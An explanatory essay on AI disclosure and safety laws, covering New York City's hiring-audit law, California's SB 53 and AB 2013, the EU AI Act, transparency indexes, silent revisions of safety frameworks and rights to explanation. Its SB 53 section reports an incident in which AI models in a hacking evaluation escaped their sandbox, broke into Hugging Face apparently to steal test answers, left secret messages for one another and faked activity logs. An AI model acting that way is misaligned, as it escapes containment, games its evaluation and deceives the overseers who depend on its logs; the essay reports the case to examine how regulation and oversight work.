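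The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). These changes make enforcement more likely, but the definition still lets employers decide whether they are covered.

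The law changed what some employers do, even while nobody was enforcing it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers avoiding the tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because the person who now reads their applications may be fairer or less fair than the software, and no law requires an audit of that person.

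### A law about training data

California's AB 2013 covers the data developers use to train generative AI, which applicants and customers never see. Developers must post a summary of where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether any of it was personal or copyrighted, whether they bought or licensed it, and how they processed it. Shen and colleagues use the law to illustrate three ways disclosure can fail, which they call gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

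A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book can learn from the summary that the data include copyrighted works. This doesn't help her, since the same is true of nearly any model trained on large parts of the internet. She needs to be able to submit the title and get a yes or no. No current disclosure law requires this "membership access", as Shen and colleagues call it, and that is the *specification gap*. People who want training data to represent the public fairly have the same problem, because they would need to examine a large random sample of the data and are legally entitled only to a description. Even a representative dataset wouldn't guarantee an unbiased model, since developers can introduce new biases, just as they can correct for skewed data during training.

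The enforcement gap is wider. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and has no procedure for checking whether a summary is accurate. California's attorney general could probably sue under a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency rules can cost €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The novelist could try suing under the same California law, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its use of her book, not because it used the book. An honest summary may also help her bring a copyright claim worth far more than $2,500. Shen and colleagues conclude that a rational developer might prefer to break the disclosure law.

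Checking a summary from outside is also very difficult. A model can retain a text without ever reproducing it on request, so the novelist can't rule out that the developer trained on her book just because she fails to extract it. Even if she succeeds, that doesn't necessarily prove the book was used. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data, apparently by combining similar fragments.

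The *impact gap* would remain even with a detailed, accurate summary if nobody could use it, or if developers found it easier to change the description than the data. A developer can truthfully write "publicly available online content", or list thousands of sources without saying which ones mattered. Shen and colleagues would write the summaries for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them, rather than for ordinary customers. They also want a standard format and one website for all the summaries, since AB 2013 lets each developer publish in its own way on its own site.

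### Counting compliance in Europe

The EU AI Act has a template for the summary of training data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that don't comply. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs of a response on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets. They searched the descriptions that accompany models, datasets and demonstration apps, along with users' discussions and the notes that developers write when they change a file. Among more than four million descriptions, one million discussions and 73 million notes, they found 1,567 genuine mentions of the Act. Only about one description in 3,000 had one. (Their search for the abbreviation "AIA" also turned up some 1,400 false hits, many of them about Arosi, a language whose international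 code is "aia".)

That number is a poor measure of compliance. Most of what people share on Hugging Face isn't a general-purpose model, so the heaviest duties may not apply to it, and free and open-source models are partly exempt. A developer can publish everything the Act requires without mentioning it, and a mention doesn't show that the developer published anything useful. Most of the mentions in descriptions were short statements that the developer complied, or that compliance was someone else's responsibility. One developer claimed an exemption based on a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. For most of the data, the search also stopped on 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible.

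Checking whether the required facts are there would be more informative. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki that did this for 11,682 popular datasets and found that only 3.47 per cent described their source data. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found one apparent change to a product. A message on the site announced the withdrawal of two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026 and partly to tidy up the company's range of models. The Act may therefore have only hastened a withdrawal that would have happened anyway.

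The Digital Services Act, Europe's law on online platforms, combines disclosure with a central register and a regulator that issues fines. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have had to send a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, with reasons, to a public database. This solves some of New York's problems, because researchers know which companies must report and can find all the records in one place and format. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter, so some of what the platforms reported must have been wrong.

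In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about who had verified an account, that its register of advertisements lacked required information, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix the check marks and 90 to produce a plan for the rest. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Act, and four campaigners from entering the country. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The case shows that a regulator can punish a failure to disclose, though the fine came two years after the investigation opened and led to a diplomatic dispute. We can't tell from the fine alone whether users were less misled afterwards.

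### What happened when researchers named companies

The best-known evidence that publicity changes an AI product is several years old and didn't come from a disclosure law. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

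Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, and all three released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
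| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The table doesn't prove that naming companies works, though I think most readers would bet that it does, because the improvements were large and quick, and they were greatest for the people the audit was about. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much they improved without being named. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent then, it would have improved by almost 19 points without any publicity, nearly as much as Microsoft did. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the three companies at random, and all of them might have been working on new versions before the audit appeared. A company could also improve its score on photographs like these without improving as much on photographs taken in a dark street or by a cheap camera.

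The audited companies also sold access to their systems over the internet, so outsiders could send in photographs and count the errors themselves. Most checks on AI lack this advantage. A job applicant, for example, can't test an employer's screening tool this way. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether its tool needs an audit, then picks and pays the auditor.

### Scoring companies on openness

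The Foundation Model Transparency Index tests whether publicity can make companies disclose more without a legal duty. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored developers of large AI models on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. At the launch, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said they hoped the ranking would motivate companies to improve (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of that rise came from developers releasing information they hadn't made public before, on about 17 questions each on average.

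The average score then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). Some companies became more secretive, but the 2025 edition also added questions, made several of the old ones harder, and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Any of these changes could lower the average by itself. For example, if ten companies each scored 58 and three newcomers each scored 10, the average would be 47, even if none of the original ten had become less open.

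Comparing each company's own 2024 and 2025 scores removes the effect of the newcomers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The questions also changed, so part of each fall may come from the harder test. Scoring the companies' 2025 disclosures with the 2024 questions would be the simplest way to find out. The comparison with 2023 has the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the 2025 average four points above the first edition's, but the two editions scored companies on different questions.

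The scores also measure only openness, so a company could earn a point by disclosing that it pays its data labellers poorly and still not raise their pay. The Index does show fairly clearly that voluntary openness is fragile. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, and a company can change its priorities in a year.

### What would count as good evidence

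None of this work shows that a disclosure law for AI made a product less harmful. To show that, a researcher would need to know which companies the law covers, measure harm before and after it takes effect, and compare the change with that at similar companies the law doesn't cover. The researcher would also need to measure harm independently of the disclosures. Otherwise, a company that reports more honestly will look worse than one that hides its failures.

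For New York, researchers could send matched fictitious applications to employers in the city and in places without such a law, and record who gets called back. Suppose that white applicants were four percentage points more likely than equally qualified Black applicants to get a call, both inside and outside the city. If the gap fell to two points in New York and three elsewhere after the law took effect, then

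effect of the law = (2 − 4) − (3 − 4) = −1 percentage point

provided that the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. That was the assumption that failed for the Los Angeles restaurant grades, so researchers should check it over several years before the law. They would also have to find out which employers had used software and which had dropped it, since a smaller gap could come from better tools or from no tools. And if a vendor improved its tool for customers everywhere, the comparison would make the law look weaker than it was. It is too late to collect the earlier data for Local Law 144, but a city that is about to pass a similar law could start now.

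The gap in the *Gender Shades* evidence would be easier to close. Researchers could test 40 companies' systems privately, publish the results for 20 chosen at random, and test all 40 again a year later on photographs that no company had seen. This would raise an ethical problem, because the researchers would stay silent for a year about serious faults they knew of in the other 20 systems. They could reduce this problem by telling every company its own results at the start. The experiment would then measure what public naming adds to a private warning, which is also closer to what a legislature has to decide.

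## Can published safety commitments bind the companies building the most capable models?

New York City and the EU tell companies what to disclose, whereas California law requires developers of the most capable AI models to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. The rules go in a *safety framework*, which describes how a developer will test for and respond to severe risks from its models. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers wrote these documents voluntarily at first, most of them after an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

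### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

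Suppose a company called Northgate is above both thresholds and is preparing a new model. It must have a framework on its website covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model from theft. These topics all concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control, so the law would not cover a model that wrongly refused thousands of loans.

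Northgate decides what to promise. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Northgate could promise that an outside laboratory will test every model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, or it could write that it considers outside testing where appropriate. It must comply with whichever it writes, but it can change the text. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could work under a weaker rule for nearly a month before anyone outside knew.

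When Northgate releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so Northgate must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from that use, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

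Northgate must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
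- the developer loses control of the model, and this hurts or kills someone
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

These reports are confidential as well, though the office must give the legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

A broken promise may be visible only from inside the company, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Northgate may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation or a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager, and it must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, Northgate must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing,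 managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a skipped test must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

A company that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish or report faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If skipping the promised pathogen test let Northgate release its model a month early and earn an extra $40 million, it would still be $39 million better off after paying that fine. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court might count several, but it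 would need to count 40 to cancel the gain.

### An ambiguous promise

The first public dispute over a framework began within six weeks. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models that posed a "high" cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

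OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute measures.

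A judge could decide what the framework meant, but neither the Midas Project nor OpenAI's customers can bring the case, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI may well have complied, but the ambiguity in its own document helped its defence, and clearer wording would have left it much less to argue.

### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. It confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated set of computers whose only outside connection was a service that fetches software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the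 answers to the test. The California Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

In August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported anything like that from this hack.

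Whether the rule on deception applied is less clear, because that rule doesn't require anyone to be hurt. KQED interprets the rule's exception for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Later in August, two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this behavior was reportable if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

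Even a report to the state would have stayed confidential. The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

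California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are, and that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. The case may not settle whether a developer has to keep the promises in its framework, because older consumer-protection laws already forbid companies to mislead the public. No developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 yet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

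### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois have passed laws that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls nearly identical to California's in their definitions, duties and enforcement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

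Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction requires this. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual audits. An audit should make it harder for a company to break a clear promise unnoticed, but it helps much less with a vague one. An auditor can easily find out whether Northgate sent its model to an outside laboratory, but can hardly fault the company for failing to "consider" doing so. Who picks and pays the auditor will also matter, as it does for audits of hiring software in New York City.

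*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Congress might replace all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would apply the three states' approach nationwide.

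The EU also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves, but it gives a regulator a larger role. Developers can choose to sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them either way. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with an account of how and why the text has changed. The Act's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

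Europe's incident reporting also has gaps. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

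### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can hardly be held to a promise that it can drop without anyone noticing. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every version still publicly available. Only seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, tracing 710 commitments between the old text and the new.

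A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what consequences would follow. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

Suppose Northgate replaces "an outside laboratory will test every model" with "we may commission outside tests". If its announcement explains that outside testing is now optional, the change is *announced*. If it mentions an "updated approach to outside testing", the change is *partially announced*, because readers learn which commitment moved but not how. If it doesn't mention testing at all, the change is *silent*. The strict form of the measure counts partial announcements as silent and the lenient form does not:

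strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64 per cent

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30 per cent

These rates come from eight of the twelve pairs. The other four belong to xAI, which published no account of its changes at all.

Longer explanations did not help much. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to leave fewer unmentioned, but eight pairs are too few to be sure. Anthropic published a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest one. That revision contained 86 material changes, and 27 of them went unmentioned even on the lenient measure. One removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

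Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, once had a threshold for models that accelerate AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version dropped the doubling and the dates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs.

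The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48 per cent. Some weakened commitments may also have been bad ones, such as a promise to run a test that no longer measured anything useful. The finding about silence is therefore more worrying than the one about weakening, because a company with a good reason to drop a promise could have said so.

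The study's main weakness is its coding. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own revisions account for 42 per cent of the changes behind the silence rates. Nobody coded the documents independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. This distinction affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. On the same sample, the two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 per cent, against Zhu's 58, so the broad result probably holds.

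The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework into commitments. When Zhu counted changed sections instead, 49 per cent were silent on the strict measure and 20 per cent on the lenient one. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether these rates are unusually high.

These results cannot show what effect SB 53 had, because different companies revised their frameworks before and after it took effect and there was no comparison group. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. If the law's duty to justify changes made companies less likely to leave them unexplained, the effect was too small to detect in eight pairs.

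Zhu wants developers to list every material change, state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and do so in a form that readers can check against the text. The statement "we made our safeguards more flexible" could satisfy SB 53's duty to justify a change, but it would not satisfy Zhu's proposal. Anyone who has both versions can already compare them with free software, so the proposal would help most when the old version is no longer available. For example, Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of a separate compliance document, and developers have replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, though only two of those replacements were material.

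A list of changes would not make a poor framework good. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Zhu considers this the most thorough assessment so far, but a score applies only to the version the assessors read. If a developer weakens its framework without announcing it, people may keep citing a score for promises the developer no longer makes.

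### Who can look inside?

Comparing documents can reveal that a company has changed a promise, but not whether it kept the promise. Checking that requires access to the company's models, records and staff.

METR had some of that access when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

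The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

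The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it but may never realise that a question was excluded. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

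Bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers, whereas embedded assessors have only the powers the company grants them. California doesn't require a developer to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Few people can do this work, and METR took part in all of these arrangements, so if it made a mistake or lost its access, few others would be in a position to notice.

### Do self-written rules reward vagueness?

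*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for California's approach. If legislators write detailed rules now, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose the public to serious risks. So the state lets developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. What the state learns can then inform better laws. Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is sufficient, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about enough serious incidents.

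Making a voluntary commitment legally binding has some value even if the company wrote the commitment itself. Brookings, a think tank, argues that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which makes competition between them fairer. A developer that pays for the outside tests it promised has less reason to fear a rival that only pretends to run them.

Critics can reply that a company which writes its own duties will learn to write weaker ones. If Northgate promises an outside test of every model, one missed test is a violation, but if it promises only to consider outside tests, it can skip them all without breaking its promise. Its lawyers will probably prefer the second version, and SB 53 accepts either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's floor as low because a company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as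 long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that SB 53 has made it stronger. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of the changes made to existing commitments before the law took effect weakened them, compared with 72 per cent of those made afterwards. There were too few revisions for the drop to show improvement, but one would expect a rise if the law had led many developers to weaken their commitments. Developers also had other reasons to do so, including competition. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

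The small fine may also explain why the law has had no obvious effect in either direction. A $1 million penalty gives Northgate little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to avoid making one. California could raise the fine closer to Europe's, but specific promises would then be riskier to make, and companies would have more reason to write vague ones. To prevent that, the state would have to require some specific content, such as a measurable threshold for each risk and a stated consequence for crossing it. Officials would then need to know which thresholds make sense, but California let companies write their own frameworks because officials didn't yet know this.

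## What does a legal right to an explanation give the person who uses it?

Several laws give the woman who wanted a loan for her van a right to more information about her own application, which she can't get from published frameworks and audits. Suppose she borrows as a private consumer. As before, her file contains a stranger's unpaid debt of 4,000 (in dollars or euros), and she scored 540 against a cut-off of 600. Where she lives determines what she can find out and what she can do next.

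| Law | What triggers the right | What she should receive | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | The main specific reasons, and the source of any credit report | 30 days from a completed application | Dispute the record, reapply or sue |
| EU data protection law | Her request, after a solely automated decision | How the system used her data to reach the result | One month, extendable by two | Contest the decision before a person, complain or sue |
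| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Her request, after a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Complain to a regulator |
| Colorado | A refusal or much worse terms that a tool materially influenced | The decision, the tool's role and her rights | 30 days from the decision | Correct data and ask for human review |
| California | A significant decision without real human involvement | A notice beforehand and, on request, the logic and output | 45 days from her request, extendable | Opt out or appeal to a person |

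### The American refusal letter

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that software refused her. The lender must either state its main reasons or tell her she has 60 days to ask for them.

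Under Regulation B, a bank that denies credit must give the applicant the specific reasons it actually used. It can't just tell her that she missed its minimum score or fell short of its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so its letter might cite only "delinquent past or present credit obligations", a phrase from the government's sample form, without naming the debt.

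A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes that letter more useful. Because the bank relied on a broker's repayment records, it must name the broker and tell her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. She can then spot the stranger's debt and dispute it, and the broker normally has 30 days to investigate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, concluded in 2022 guidance that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest phrase on the sample form if the real reason was something else. This guidance only interprets the regulation. In May 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents, and it also dropped many enforcement cases that year, so lenders have less reason to fear the Bureau. But even if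 all the guidance were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it, and the applicant can sue over it herself.

### The European argument

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed in Europe. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017).

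Their argument depended on where the words appear. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" is in a recital, a passage that helps courts interpret a European law but creates no duties by itself. Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result, but doesn't mention explanation. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences". Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to learn how a system works in general, which a company could satisfy before making any decision. On that reading, the bank would only have to tell the van buyer that it considers debts and income.

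Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. A general description of credit scoring wouldn't help the van buyer do that. They also doubted that one can always separate the system from the decision, since anyone who knows a simple model's rules and her own data can work out why it refused her.

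The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled most of this, largely in favour of the critics. Its first major ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

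The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the scorer has no duty to explain it. A lender therefore can't remove the protection by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. A clerk who really weighs other evidence might still take the decision outside Article 22, but the Court didn't specify how much weighing is enough.

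### What an explanation must contain

The second ruling came in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the logic behind the check and spent years in dispute over the answer.

The Court recognised a right to an explanation of how the system had used the customer's data to reach the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. For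 the van buyer, it might read, "Without the unpaid debt of €4,000, your score would have been 640 and we would have approved the loan."

That sentence would help her far more than the formula, and it would reveal very little about the model. If a company still claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy. This stops the company from judging its own claim, but the applicant may have to wait a long time for a decision. The Court also ruled that a country can't exempt trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

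With the explanation, she can ask the bank to correct the debt and have a person reconsider the refusal. SCHUFA has announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that people can calculate themselves. The ruling may have encouraged that change, though SCHUFA had already faced years of criticism for its secrecy.

The European Commission proposed amending these rules in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The proposal would make it easier for a company to justify automating a decision as necessary for a contract, even when a person could have made the decision. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might claim that someone who mainly wants a loan is abusing the right, although correcting a false debt is clearly a data protection purpose.

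### The AI Act's narrower addition

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk, which includes most credit scoring of individuals. It must also have legal or similarly serious effects on someone who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

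The article excludes critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage electricity supply, and cases where other European or national law restricts the right. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it sets no deadline. Breaches of it aren't listed in the Act's own schedule of large fines, so penalties depend on national law.

Lawmakers have postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 until then, because the postponed rules include the provision that classifies a system as high-risk. One could argue that Article 86 already applies, since it is in a different chapter.

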